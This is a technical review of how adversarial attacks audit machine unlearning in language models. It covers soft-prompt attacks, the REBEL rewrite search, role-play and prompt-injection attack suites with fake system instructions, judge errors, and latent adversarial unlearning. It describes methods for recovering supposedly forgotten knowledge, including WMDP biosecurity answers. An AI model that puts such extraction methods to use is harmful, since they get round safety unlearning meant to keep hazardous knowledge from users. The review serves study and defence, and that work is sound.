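In *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) also ran the attack on a model that never learned the data. They wanted to find out whether the effort needed to elicit an answer shows if a model has forgotten it. The reasoning is that, if unlearning works, a forgotten answer should be harder to elicit from the unlearned model than from one that still knows it.

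Their attack is similar to the one above, but it targets the complete answer. They learned the vectors separately for each question, in up to 3,000 steps. If the attack failed, they doubled the number of vectors, up to 16, and tried again. They measured difficulty by the average number of vectors (which they call soft tokens) that an answer needed, over five repetitions.

The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 and Llama 3 on TOFU and applied seven unlearning methods to make them forget 10% of its fictional authors. They also attacked the models before fine-tuning, as a reference, because the authors are invented and Llama 2 came out before TOFU.

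| Model | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Never trained on TOFU | 3.07 | 3.11 |
| Trained on TOFU, no unlearning | 2.95 | 3.21 |
| Unlearned with gradient ascent | 3.34 | 3.21 |
| Unlearned with NPO | 3.11 | 3.12 |
| Unlearned with rejection tuning | 3.40 | 3.33 |

The other four methods needed an average of between 3.06 and 3.24 vectors. About three vectors were enough for every model, including those that had never been trained on the invented authors. With 10,000 steps instead of 3,000, Chen and colleagues could elicit every answer with one or two vectors. A successful attack therefore gives no information about whether the model had ever learned the answer.

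They also ran Welch's t-tests, which check whether two averages differ by more than chance would explain, on every pair of models of the same type. No difference was significant. The lowest p-value was 0.509, for the Llama 2 model with rejection tuning (average 3.40) against the one with no unlearning (average 2.95).

The tests seem to use a small part of the data. With the reported standard deviations of 3.20 and 3.35, a p-value of 0.509 implies about 47 measurements per model, although the forget set has 400 questions. With 47 measurements, a difference must exceed about 1.3 vectors to be significant, which is large relative to the average of three. With 400, the same averages would give a p-value of about 0.05. So the tests do not establish that all the models are equally hard to attack, and a larger test might find a small effect of unlearning. Even then, the attack could not show whether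 a single answer survived, because the reference models also produced the answers.

Chen and colleagues also compared the learned vectors themselves. They trained a classifier to separate vectors learned on the untouched model from vectors learned on the fine-tuned one. The classifier fit its training vectors but could not confidently assign vectors from the unlearned models to either group.

### How much a vector can hold

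To test the limits of the attack, Chen and colleagues dropped the question and used soft prompts to make the model output strings of characters drawn at random from 94 printable ones. One vector was enough for a string of 150 characters, and ten were enough for more than 400. At each length, they succeeded with all five strings they tried, although some attempts needed up to ten restarts. Their list of contributions gives these lengths in tokens, but the experiment and the abstract both use characters.

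No model can have learned these strings, so the information must come from the soft prompt's vectors. This is an extreme form of running the suffix search for Boston instead of Durham, and it confirms that soft prompts can force answers the model does not know.

A rough calculation shows how much room a soft prompt has. A character chosen at random from 94 carries log₂ 94 ≈ 6.55 bits, so a string of 150 carries about 983 bits. That is only about 1.5% of the 65,536 bits in one vector of 4,096 numbers stored with 16 bits each. A GCG suffix of 20 tokens, each from a vocabulary of 128,000, carries at most 339 bits, which is enough for the name of a town in Maine but not for a random string of 150 characters. Chen and colleagues likewise suggest that searches over real tokens may suit audits better because they are weaker, though they leave this open.

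They explain the result by comparing the attack to prompt tuning, which adapts a language model to a task by training a few input vectors and leaving the weights unchanged. Prompt tuning normally uses many examples of a task, but the attack uses a single question and answer, so it trains on the forgotten fact and stores the result in the prompt. Ren and colleagues interpret the finding the same way and call the attack's successes false positives.

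### How far the objection reaches

Chen and colleagues present their results as a problem for soft-prompt audits in general and cite *Soft Prompt Threats* as an example of the attack they are testing, but their experiments only cover targets that contain the complete answer. They say a partial answer would probably be enough to elicit the rest, but they do not test this. The result therefore does not directly undermine an attack whose target is "Sure, the answer is", because an attacker could learn that phrase perfectly and still have no information about which names the model should produce next.

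The conference version, published that November, makes a narrower claim than the preprint. In its abstract, Chen and colleagues write that soft-prompt attacks "can be an inadequate tool", and they limit the demonstration to a "strong auditor setting", where the auditor has the weights and already knows the text to elicit.

The results do not show that the unlearning methods worked, either. An attack that extracts the answer from every model cannot distinguish a model that forgot from one that did not. When Chen and colleagues questioned Eldan and Russinovich's Harry Potter model in a chat format, it revealed all the supposedly forgotten information after they reworded the questions by hand. A reworded question can hardly contain the answer unless its writer put it there on purpose, so this is better evidence that the knowledge survived than anything their soft prompts produced.

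Chen and colleagues' soft-prompt results for the Harry Potter model are also less informative than those for TOFU. The unlearned model needed between 4.12 and 6.50 vectors per answer, depending on the question format, and Llama 3, which had not been through unlearning, needed 5.61. But Llama 3 has almost certainly learned about Harry Potter, so it cannot serve as a reference for a model that never learned the material. They left out the original Llama 2 because it had helped write the test questions. They conclude that this benchmark is a poor test of unlearning.

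### Designs that can reveal surviving knowledge

The most important condition is that the target contains neither the answer nor a strong hint of it. Avoiding hints takes care when each question has its own opening, so a fixed phrase is safer. With such a target, each correct name has to come from the model, apart from lucky guesses.

Held-out questions are essential when the attacker learns from real answers, because the learned prompt could then contain those answers. This applies to the suffix searches, where searching on the test questions themselves gave the largest gains. When the target is an opening phrase, the vectors contain no answers, and a held-out test instead checks whether they work on questions the attacker has not seen, as a real attacker would need.

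Lucky guesses are still possible, and many tries make them common. If a question has four plausible answers, a model that picks one at random will almost certainly give the right one somewhere in 100 replies. The remedy is to run the same attack, with the same number of tries, on the original model and on a reference model as well. If S stands for the score under attack, the share of knowledge that survived unlearning is roughly

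$$R = \frac{S_{\text{unlearned}} - S_{\text{reference}}}{S_{\text{original}} - S_{\text{reference}}}$$

Suppose the original model scores 80%, the unlearned model 31%, and the reference model 5%. Then R = 26/75, or about 35%. Schwinn and colleagues report only the unlearned model's score, so R cannot be calculated for their attack. In the TOFU experiment of Chen and colleagues, all three models score 100% under a sufficiently long attack, so R becomes zero divided by zero. No statistical test on that design can show whether the forgotten answers were still in the model, however many questions it includes.

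The attack also has to be weak enough to leave a gap between the reference model and the others. Limiting the number of vectors is not enough, since one vector can hold a long random string. The number and size of the steps probably matter more. In the experiments of Schwinn and colleagues, no number in a vector could move by more than 0.1 in total. Chen and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.005 over 3,000 steps, which allows a total movement of roughly 15. A developer could start with a very small limit on movement and raise it gradually, recording the scores of all three models at each stage. Once the reference model starts giving the forgotten answers, a stronger attack provides little evidence about what is still stored in the unlearned model. The same check would be useful for attacks run during training, because an attack that injects answers would train the model to resist vectors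 that carry the answer instead of removing the answer from the model.

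## What do attackers that rewrite the question in ordinary language recover?

An attacker who can only chat with a model can't use soft prompts, but can still ask the same question in many ways. In the Dynamic Unlearning Attack experiments, GPT-4 rewrote each question once, and the searched suffixes worked better. Newer attacks let a language model try thousands of rewrites and use the replies to improve them. Because the rewrites are fluent, they also evade a common defence against suffixes, which is to block text to which a language model assigns low probability.

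### How the search works

Rybak, Batorski and colleagues (2026), in *REBEL*, use three models. The target is the unlearned model, the attacker writes rewrites of a question, and the judge compares the target's replies with the forgotten answer. The attacker and the judge are both Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. For each question, the search runs as follows:

1. The target answers the plain question. If the judge rules that the reply leaks the forgotten answer, the search ends.
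2. The attacker writes 1,500 rewrites, which may, for example, present the question as fiction or give the target a role to play.
3. The target answers each rewrite. The judge gives each reply a score from 0 to 1 and a yes-or-no verdict, and a single yes ends the search as a success.
4. If there is no yes, the search keeps the 20 rewrites with the highest scores, and the attacker writes 80 new versions of each.
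5. Three smaller rounds follow in the same way. After that, the search counts as a failure.

The score guides this search as the loss guides a suffix search. A reply that hints at the answer gets a middling score, which helps the search find promising rewrites before any of them succeeds. The attacker is instructed to try a different idea if the score is below 0.3, to rephrase the same idea if it is between 0.3 and 0.8, and to change only details if it is higher.

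A full search runs the target on up to 4,220 rewritten questions (1,500 + 1,600 + 600 + 320 + 200). This is far fewer runs than a GCG search needs, although the attacker and the judge also have to run for each rewrite.

The attacker needs only chat access to the target, but the search requires the forgotten answer, which both the attacker and the judge receive. An outsider who doesn't know the answer would need a rewrite found for one question to work on another, and Rybak and colleagues did not test whether it does. An outsider also may not know what the model was supposed to forget. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* treats finding the forgotten questions through ordinary queries as an attack in itself.

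### What REBEL recovered from TOFU

Rybak and colleagues attacked a 1-billion-parameter Llama model that had unlearned 20 of TOFU's invented authors, a set of 400 questions. They tested seven unlearning methods: NPO, RMU, gradient difference, SimNPO, AltPO, IdkNLL and IdkDPO. SimNPO is a version of NPO that doesn't use the frozen original model. AltPO trains the model to prefer a made-up alternative to the forgotten answer, and IdkDPO trains it to prefer "I don't know". IdkNLL is rejection tuning.

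They compared the search with two baselines that never change the question. One asks the question once, and the other, from *Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025), samples k replies and scores the most revealing one. The table shows the percentage of questions for which the judge found at least one leak.

| Unlearning method | Plain question, one reply | Plain question, 1,000 replies | REBEL, up to 4,220 rewrites |
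|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 2.00 | 45.25 | 60.00 |
| NPO | 4.75 | 18.75 | 36.25 |
| AltPO | 1.50 | 13.25 | 30.00 |
| IdkDPO | 0.00 | 4.75 | 22.00 |
| IdkNLL | 0.50 | 3.25 | 22.00 |
| RMU | 0.25 | 1.75 | 16.50 |
| Gradient difference | 0.00 | 1.75 | 8.25 |

REBEL found more leaks than sampling for every method, but it also had about four times as many tries. For SimNPO, going from 500 to 1,000 samples raised the rate from 41.25% to 45.25%. If each further doubling added another 4 points, 4,220 samples would reach about 54%, so the extra tries may explain more than half of REBEL's lead. For IdkDPO, the same doubling added only a quarter of a point, so more sampling would probably not have come close to REBEL's 22%. This makes sense because IdkDPO trains the model to refuse particular questions, and a rewritten question no longer looks like one of them.

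It is less clear how much the judge's feedback contributes. Rybak and colleagues report that most successes come in the early rounds. In a trial on SimNPO with 200 questions, a schedule with a few wide rounds succeeded on 47.5% and one with many narrow rounds on 51.0%. They did not compare the attack with 4,220 rewrites of the plain question made without feedback, which might recover nearly as much.

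### What REBEL recovered from WMDP

For WMDP, Rybak and colleagues used 100 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. This version of the search requires more than chat access, because the attacker sees the probability that the target gives to each of the four options. A rewrite succeeds if the correct option becomes the most likely.

The six unlearned models answered 21% to 32% of plain questions correctly, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Under REBEL, accuracy was 93% for IdkNLL, 85% for UNDIAL (which trains a model to imitate its own predictions with the forgotten answer made less likely), 69% for IdkDPO, 60% for NPO, 33% for SimNPO and 31% for gradient difference.

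SimNPO's low rate may not mean that it removed more knowledge. In the two SimNPO examples that Rybak and colleagues print, the model gives option B probabilities of 0.85 and 0.82, and each of the other options also gets nearly the same probability in both. A model that prefers the same letter whatever the question would score about 25%, and attacks would have trouble changing its answers. Two examples can't establish that SimNPO has this preference, but checking all 100 questions would be easy.

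The answer format also affects how much an attack recovers. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* reports that an optimised prefix raised an unlearned model's accuracy on WMDP's biology questions to 53.9% when the model chose a letter, but only to 26.3% when it wrote out the answer. REBEL's rates on WMDP may therefore overstate how much a user could get from the same models in conversation.

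NPO looks much weaker than SimNPO on WMDP (60% against 33%) and much stronger on TOFU (36.25% against 60%), although the two score about equally on standard measures of forgetting on both benchmarks. Rybak and colleagues conclude that standard measures do not predict what an adaptive attacker can recover. Their results support this but don't give a stable ranking of the methods.

### Methods that looked good on plain questions

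*Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, August 2026) compares six unlearning methods on TOFU with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. NPO, SimNPO, AltPO and RMU change the model's weights. The other two change only the input. SPUL adds a learned soft prompt that steers the model away from the facts to be forgotten, and ICUL puts examples with wrong answers before the question.

The main measure on plain questions was TOFU's forget quality, the p-value of a test that compares the unlearned model with a reference model. A high value means the test found no clear difference. When the models had to forget two authors, SimNPO scored 0.999, NPO and AltPO 0.919, RMU 0.765, ICUL 0.405 and SPUL 0.266. With 20 authors, ICUL and SPUL fell to 0.006 and 0.001. Some of that fall may be because the test detects differences more easily with 400 questions than with 40. For the same reason,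 a score of 0.999 on 40 questions is weak evidence of forgetting.

Gupta and colleagues then attacked only the four methods that change the weights, using the 40 questions about two authors. They ran eight suites of attacks in four categories. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote the attacks and revised those that failed. The judge, a second copy of Llama 3.1 fine-tuned on TOFU, scored each reply's leakage from 0 to 1, and a score above 0.2 counted as a success.

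| Category | Attack suites | Success rates across the four methods |
|---|---|---|
| Role-playing | The target plays a character without restrictions | 75.0–87.5% |
| Prompt injection | Claims of authority; fake system instructions | 82.5–90.0% |
| Rephrasing | Direct request; hypothetical scenario; multiple choice; structured reasoning | 45.0–85.0% |
| Knowledge routing | A text for the target to complete | 72.5–95.0% |

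On average, the attacks succeeded 72.8% of the time against NPO, 74.7% against SimNPO, 75.3% against AltPO and 84.3% against RMU, compared with 87.5% against what Gupta and colleagues call the "unprotected base model". Taken at face value, these rates mean that the three methods that looked best on plain questions all failed, and that rewording the questions undid almost all the forgetting.

There are two reasons to doubt this reading. First, the direct suite succeeded 77.5% to 82.5% of the time, though it asks for little more than a full factual answer to the original question. Either plain questions also often reveal the forgotten facts or the judge is lenient, and Gupta and colleagues do not report the same judge's scores for plain questions. Second, it is unclear which model the 87.5% refers to. They probably mean the model trained on TOFU before unlearning, but they also use "base" for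 the original Llama, which never saw the invented authors. If they mean the original Llama, the success rates would not be evidence that knowledge survived unlearning.

They also put the plain questions to the models in seven other languages, and only 33 of 1,116 replies (2.95%) leaked by a different measure, ROUGE-L above 0.3. They do not say what language the replies were in. If a model replied to a Hindi question in Hindi, its words would hardly overlap with an English reference answer even if the answer was correct. The experiment found no leaks in Hindi, Arabic or Japanese, so the low rate may partly be due to how leaks were scored.

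### What a judge counts as a leak

To test their judge, Gupta and colleagues had one of the researchers check ten replies without seeing the scores. The researcher agreed with the judge on seven. Of the seven replies that the judge had counted as leaks, two were wrong. In one of them, the model said a writer's parents were an architect and a journalist, when they were a florist and a game developer.

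The threshold is low, but raising it would not fully solve the problem, because a wrong answer can score higher than a correct one. The made-up jobs scored 0.739, while three replies that repeated the reference answer word for word scored 0.646, 0.629 and 0.412. A threshold of 0.5 would therefore miss the real leak that scored 0.412 and still count the made-up jobs as a leak. Near the current threshold, a correct answer scored 0.190 and an entirely wrong one scored 0.189.

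Gupta and colleagues also defend the judge by citing its strong correlation with ROUGE-L (0.924 over 1,280 replies). But ROUGE-L can give a high score to a reply that repeats the reference answer's wording and gets the fact wrong, as may have happened in the soft-prompt results on TOFU. The reply about the parents has a recall of 79% because 11 of the reference answer's 14 words reappear in order.

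REBEL's judge is much stricter. It counts a person's name as leaked only if the reply contains the full name, and it is instructed to rule against a leak when uncertain. Partial leaks guide the search but do not count as successes. This strictness causes the opposite error, in which the judge misses real leaks. When asked where the invented author Hina Ameen grew up, the unlearned model correctly said Karachi, but the judge scored the reply 0.20 and did not count it. TOFU's near-zero rates on plain questions may therefore be too low.

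Rybak and colleagues argue that such errors mostly make the attack look weaker than it is. That is plausible for a single reply, but the search stops at the first yes and so collects rare mistakes in the attack's favour. Suppose the judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000. The chance of at least one false alarm in 4,220 tries is

$$1-(1-0.0001)^{4220} \approx 34\%$$

compared with about 10% in 1,000 tries. Real errors probably cluster on a few questions, which would lower these figures. Rybak and colleagues found no false alarms when they checked high-scoring replies by hand, though they do not give the number of replies. They did find one in a baseline run, where the forgotten "fact" was that nobody knew whether an author was writing a new book. The model invented a title, and the judge called it a leak.

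Other judges define a leak differently. The one in *Decouple to Forget* (2026) is told to count partial disclosure as a leak. In *Harry Potter is Still Here!*, precision, the share of flagged replies that really contained a leak, ranged from 28% to 100% on 50 test questions, depending on the judge model and its instructions. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) that many comparisons of attack success rates use figures that aren't comparable. SimNPO's 60% under REBEL and 74.7% under Gupta and colleagues' attacks aren't comparable either, because they come from different models, forget sets and judges.

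### When the attacker puts the answer in the question

A rewrite can give the model the answer, as a suffix or a soft prompt can. On TOFU, REBEL instructs its attacker not to include the answer, but Rybak and colleagues report no check that it follows this instruction. In the Hina Ameen example it didn't, since both printed rewrites mention Karachi, and the search ends in success when the model describes the city's landscape. The model had already named Karachi when asked the plain question, so it did retain the knowledge in this case, but the same kind of rewrite could produce an apparent leak from a model that had no such knowledge.

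Hints in a rewritten question are harder to detect. For an author who writes in the *Star Wars* genre, the successful rewrite asks about a fictional universe instead of a genre, which makes *Star Wars* easy to guess.

The WMDP version has no rule against including the answer, and its instructions even encourage the attacker to argue against the strongest wrong option and add keywords that fit only the correct one. One of the printed rewrites asks about a different property from the original question, so the option counted as correct no longer answers it. The 93% for IdkNLL is therefore poor evidence that the model remembered the answers. Prompts can raise scores in this way. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* describes a prefix, found on a model deliberately overfitted to WMDP's biology questions, that raised the ordinary model's accuracy from 39.9% to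 53.8%.

Gupta and colleagues do not say whether their attacker sees the answer, and they report no check. None of the ten attack prompts they print adds the answer, so the judge is probably the greater source of error in their results.

Some controls are easy to add. *Harry Potter is Still Here!* counts only references to the books that do not already appear in the question, which would exclude Karachi but not an answer prompted by a subtle hint. *Graph-Guided Selective Unlearning for Language Models* (2026) uses 342 rewritten questions, each included only if the original model could answer it. This removes rewrites that are too confusing for the original model, but not those that contain the answer.

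Attacking a reference model, as Chen and colleagues did with soft prompts, would also catch hints, but neither Rybak and colleagues nor Gupta and colleagues did so. A reference model may well score above zero. Reisizadeh and colleagues asked a model retrained without certain news articles for the new number of bus route 666, and the most revealing of 64 replies gave the correct number, 669. Until someone runs REBEL on a TOFU reference model, we don't know how much of the 60% for SimNPO comes from surviving knowledge.

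## How is a model trained against an attacker that searches while it trains?

All the attacks described so far were run on models that had finished unlearning. A developer who runs the attack during unlearning has to search for a new one at every training step, because the previous attack was fitted to the previous weights.

### The saddle-point problem

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) gave this kind of training its standard form, the saddle-point problem, for image classifiers. An attacker alters each image slightly to raise the classifier's loss, and the developer looks for weights that keep the loss low anyway. In unlearning the aims are swapped, because the developer wants the model to do badly on the forgotten answers. Let

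$$L(\theta,\delta) = -\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x;\delta)$$

be the cross-entropy on the forgotten answer y to question x after the attacker has made a change δ. A low L means that the model is likely to give the answer. The attacker lowers L and the defender raises it:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{D_f}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\kappa} L(\theta,\delta)\Big]$$

The attacker can choose a different δ for each question, but one set of weights has to withstand them all. Yuan and colleagues write the same formula but call L a "negative cross-entropy loss". With that sign, the attacker would hide the answer and the defender would bring it back. They probably meant the negative log-likelihood, which is another name for the cross-entropy.

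Flipping the sign gives a loss to minimise, to which the developer adds the retain loss:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{D_f}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\kappa} \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x;\delta)\Big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{D_r}\big[\ell_r\big]$$

This is the min-max loop. The best attack changes whenever the weights change, so it might seem that the developer has to work out how. Danskin's theorem makes this unnecessary. If δ* is the best attack on the current weights, then

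$$\nabla_\theta \max_{\delta}\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x;\delta) = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x;\delta^*)$$

The developer can therefore find the attack, freeze it, and make an ordinary update.

The theorem assumes that the search found the true optimum, which is never certain in a neural network. According to *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019), it therefore does not strictly apply to adversarial training, although the method works well in practice, at least against the type of perturbation used in training. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* argues that an update against a local optimum still makes the model more resistant to that particular attack. But *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) warns that the update can be misleading if the search stops far from the optimum, and in practice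 people do stop it early.

### Why developers avoid suffix search during training

The most realistic loop would search for suffixes, because users can type them. Robust refusal dynamic defense (R2D2) does this for jailbreaks, training a chatbot to refuse harmful requests that have GCG suffixes attached. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024) gives a formula for the forward passes in each training step:

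$$b_{ut} + 2\,b_{adv} + b_{adv}\,(B+1)\,I_A$$

Here b_ut is the number of ordinary examples in the batch, b_adv the number of harmful requests, B the number of candidate suffixes per round, and I_A the number of rounds. With eight examples of each kind, 512 candidates and only five rounds, one step takes 24 + 8 × 513 × 5 = 20,544 forward passes, compared with 24 without the search.

Reusing old suffixes reduces the search needed, but search still takes most of the compute. In the R2D2 runs of *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026), each round added new suffixes to a permanent pool, then trained the model for 200 steps on 1,000 examples, 80% of them adversarial. The weight updates used less than 3% of the total compute.

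Perturbing vectors inside the model takes far less compute than searching for adversarial suffixes. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) trained a Llama 2 chatbot both ways in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*. R2D2, which searches for suffixes, took 6,558 times as many forward and backward passes as ordinary refusal training, while training against perturbed embeddings and activations took nine times as many. R2D2 therefore needed about 700 times as many passes as the perturbation method, but only about 36 times as many GPU hours, probably because a GPU can score many candidate suffixes at once.

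### Latent Adversarial Unlearning, step by step

Yuan and colleagues apply the cheaper approach to unlearning and call it Latent Adversarial Unlearning (LAU). They split the model at layer 4. The first part turns a question into activations h, and the second part turns h into a prediction. The attacker adds a vector δ between the two. For each batch, training then runs as follows:

1. Run the forget examples through the layers up to the split and store the activations h.
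2. Start from a small random δ.
3. Run h + δ through the remaining layers and compute L for the forgotten answers.
4. Move δ a small distance in the direction that lowers L. If δ is now longer than κ, shrink it back to length κ.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until δ has moved six times, then freeze it.
6. Run the forget examples again with the frozen δ in place and compute the forget loss.
7. Compute the retain loss on ordinary examples without a perturbation, add it with equal weight, and update the weights.

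Yuan and colleagues do not describe how they keep δ within the limit. The shrinking in step 4 comes from projected gradient descent, the usual method, which Sheshadri and colleagues also use.

An ordinary unlearning step makes one forward and one backward pass on the forget examples and one of each on the retain examples. LAU adds six forward and six backward passes on the forget examples. These passes skip the first four layers, where nothing changes during the attack, so in a 32-layer Llama 3 model they amount to 6 × 28/32 = 5.25 full passes in each direction. If the forget and retain batches are the same size, a LAU step takes about 7.25/2 ≈ 3.6 times as much computation as an ordinary step, which is low enough for a developer to run the attack at every step.

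Sheshadri and colleagues use a similar loop but make different choices. They found that perturbing several layers usually worked better than perturbing one, and settled on four evenly spaced layers, each with its own limit on the perturbation. They perturb only the prompt's tokens, not the answer's. A vector added at an answer token could influence the next word just as the model is about to produce it.

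### Deriving AdvGA and AdvNPO

LAU works with most losses that lower the probability of a forgotten answer. The recipe is to replace the probability on the plain question with the probability under attack. For gradient ascent this gives AdvGA:

$$\mathcal{L}_{AdvGA}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{D_f}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\kappa}\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x;\delta)\Big]$$

For NPO, the loss rises whenever the answer's probability rises, so the perturbation that maximises the probability also maximises the loss. The same inner search therefore works for AdvNPO. With π* for the probability under the strongest attack,

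$$\mathcal{L}_{AdvNPO}(\theta) = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi^*}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

(The version that Yuan and colleagues print repeats the likely notation error in their NPO formula.) By Danskin's theorem, the gradient is the gradient of AdvGA with a weight on each example:

$$W^* = \frac{2\,(\pi^*)^{\beta}}{(\pi^*)^{\beta}+\pi_0^{\beta}}$$

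Plain NPO almost stops suppressing an answer once its probability has fallen to a hundredth of the original. If a perturbation can bring the probability back to half of the original, AdvNPO with β = 1 gives the same example a weight of 2 × 0.5/1.5 ≈ 0.67. AdvNPO therefore keeps suppressing answers that seem forgotten when the model is asked the plain question but are easy to recover.

AdvNPO also starts out more aggressively than AdvGA, which gives every example a weight of 1. In the first step, the model being trained is identical to the original, so the attack already lifts π* above π_0, the original model's probability without a perturbation. If the attack doubles the probability, AdvNPO's weight is 2 × 2/3 ≈ 1.33. That weight falls once attacks stop working, while AdvGA's, like gradient ascent's, stays at 1. In Yuan and colleagues' own experiments, AdvNPO forgot far more than AdvGA.

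### A worked example with two numbers

Suppose that layer 4 produces only two numbers, and that everything after it is a single pair of weights w. The model should forget that Stephen King's family settled in Durham, Maine. The question about the family produces the activations h = (0.8, 0.6), a vector of length 1. The score, or logit, of the answer "Durham" is w·h, with no bias (a constant that would shift the score by the same amount for every question). The probability of the answer is

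$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-w\cdot h}}$$

The model also has to keep answering a question that asks which city in north-east England has a famous Norman cathedral. The answer is again Durham, and the activations are c = (0, 1).

Plain unlearning might arrive at w = (−4, 2). The logit for the forgotten answer is then −3.2 + 1.2 = −2, so its probability is 0.12. The cathedral question has a logit of 2 and a probability of 0.88. Unlearning therefore appears to have worked on plain questions.

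The attacker now adds δ to h, which changes the logit by w·δ. Among all vectors of length κ, the one that points in the same direction as w raises the logit most. It is δ* = κw/‖w‖, and the logit under attack is

$$w\cdot h + \kappa\,\|w\|$$

The length of w is √20 ≈ 4.47. With κ = 0.5, the attack adds 2.24 to the logit, raising it to 0.24, and the probability of the forgotten answer goes from 0.12 to 0.56.

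The defender wants w·h to be very negative without making w long, so the most efficient direction for w is directly away from h. The weights w = −4h = (−3.2, −2.4) have length 4 and give a logit of −4. The attack raises the logit only to −2, which is a probability of 0.12. But these weights also reduce the probability on the cathedral question to 0.08, so a developer with a retain loss can't use them. The weights (−11, 2) leave the cathedral question at 0.88 and still hold the forgotten answer to 0.12 under attack.

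| Weights w | Forgotten answer, plain question | Forgotten answer, κ = 0.5 | Cathedral question | κ that restores the forgotten answer to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−4, 2) | 0.12 | 0.56 | 0.88 | 0.45 |
| (−3.2, −2.4) | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 1.00 |
| (−11, 2) | 0.0005 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.68 |

The last column shows the distance from h to the model's decision boundary. Adversarial training increases this distance, and the retain loss limits how it can do so.

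This example confirms Danskin's theorem. The gradient of w·h + κ‖w‖ with respect to w is h + κw/‖w‖, or h + δ*, and the developer gets the same result by freezing the attack and treating it as part of the input. One inner step would be enough here because the best direction is the same wherever δ is. LAU takes several because the remaining layers of a real network are nonlinear, so the gradient changes as δ moves.

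### What κ decides

The budget κ determines which attacks the model learns to resist. The weights (−11, 2) resist attacks at κ = 0.5, but a shift of 0.7 adds 7.83 to a logit of −7.6 and raises the probability back to 0.56.

A larger budget during training doesn't always help, though. The smallest possible value of w·h is −‖w‖, because h has length 1, so the logit under attack is at least

$$-\|w\| + \kappa\,\|w\| = (\kappa-1)\,\|w\|$$

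With κ = 1 or more this is never negative, so no weights can hold the attacked probability below 0.5. Above κ = 1, the defender's best choice is w = 0, which gives every question a probability of 0.5 because the model no longer uses its activations. A negative bias would lower the attacked probability, but an attacker with no limit can still push the logit as high as they like if w is nonzero. The only remaining defence is w = 0 with a negative bias, which gives the answer to every question a probability below 0.5, including the one about the cathedral.

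The cathedral question lowers the limit on κ below 1. Without a bias, no weights can keep the cathedral question above 0.5 and the attacked question below 0.5 once κ reaches 0.8. With a bias, the limit is 0.89, the distance between h and c. At that distance, the attacker can turn the activations of the forgotten question into those of the cathedral question, for which the model should answer "Durham". The closer the neighbour knowledge lies to the forgotten fact, the smaller the attacks a model can resist while keeping that knowledge. In a real model, the layers before the split also learn, so training can move h and c apart, but the same conflict remains for any given pair of activations.

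This makes the value of κ the most important setting in LAU, but Yuan and colleagues do not report it. Sheshadri and colleagues chose theirs by trying several values, and found that results depended heavily on the perturbation's size, the layers and the dataset.

The size of κ relative to the activations matters, and it may explain a result from Yuan and colleagues. They tried the perturbation at different depths, from the input embeddings to layer 30. It didn't help at the embeddings, worked best at shallow layers, and had less and less effect at deeper ones. They attribute the failure at the embeddings to the perturbation changing the whole prompt instead of adding a suffix, but a perturbation at layer 4 can also change the whole prompt. In models of this kind, activations usually grow longer from layer to layer. If Yuan and colleagues kept the same κ throughout, it may have been too large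 for the defender to withstand at the embeddings and negligible at layer 30. Perturbing embeddings can still be useful, since Sheshadri and colleagues got their most robust chatbot by perturbing embeddings and deeper layers together.

With κ fixed, training could also weaken the attack by making the activations longer, without making the model forget. Training changes the first four layers too, and if it makes h ten times as long, the same perturbation becomes ten times smaller relative to h. Later layers rescale their inputs, so the model's behaviour on plain questions might hardly change. One pass through the forget data may be too short for this to happen, but comparing the length of the activations before and after training would show whether it does.

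### Is a hostile prompt a small perturbation?

LAU's premise is that a model that withstands disturbed activations will also withstand hostile questions. Whether this is true depends on how large a disturbance each question causes and where in the model's input the disturbance occurs.

LAU's perturbations can imitate only part of what a suffix does. In Llama models, the activations at each token depend only on that token and the ones before it, so a suffix, which comes after the question, doesn't change the activations of the question's tokens. It adds new tokens that later tokens can draw on, and it changes the activations of the few tokens between the suffix and the answer, such as those that mark the start of the model's reply. A perturbation can imitate the change at those last few tokens, but nothing in LAU corresponds to the added tokens.

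Fluent rewrites change the number and order of the words in a question, so there is often no token-by-token difference to compare with κ. But a rewrite may share with the original question the model's summary of it at the last token before the answer. A perturbation at that position is therefore a reasonable stand-in for a rewrite, if it is large enough. In the two-number example, a rewrite that moves h by 0.7 defeats a model trained with κ = 0.5, no matter how many perturbations of 0.5 the model has withstood.

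Conversely, many vectors of length κ lead to activations that no text would produce. Training against these vectors uses compute and may damage neighbour knowledge without blocking any prompt. The model may still generalise beyond the attacks it trains on, but this has to be tested by experiment.

A developer could check part of the premise without any training by measuring how far suffixes from the Dynamic Unlearning Attack, or rewrites from a search such as REBEL, move the layer-4 activations just before the answer. If most of them moved the activations by less than κ, the premise would be far more convincing. Yuan and colleagues do not report such a measurement. They do run their suffix search on LAU-trained models, which measures how well the models withstand that attack but does not show whether resisting perturbations is the reason.

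### Does the inner attacker recall the answer or inject it?

The inner attacker is given the forgotten answer and optimises a vector to produce it. Soft-prompt attacks that did the same could make the model produce answers it had never learned, and the inner search might do this too. It is weaker than those 3,000-step attacks because it has only six steps and a limit κ, but it is hard to judge how much weaker without the value of κ.

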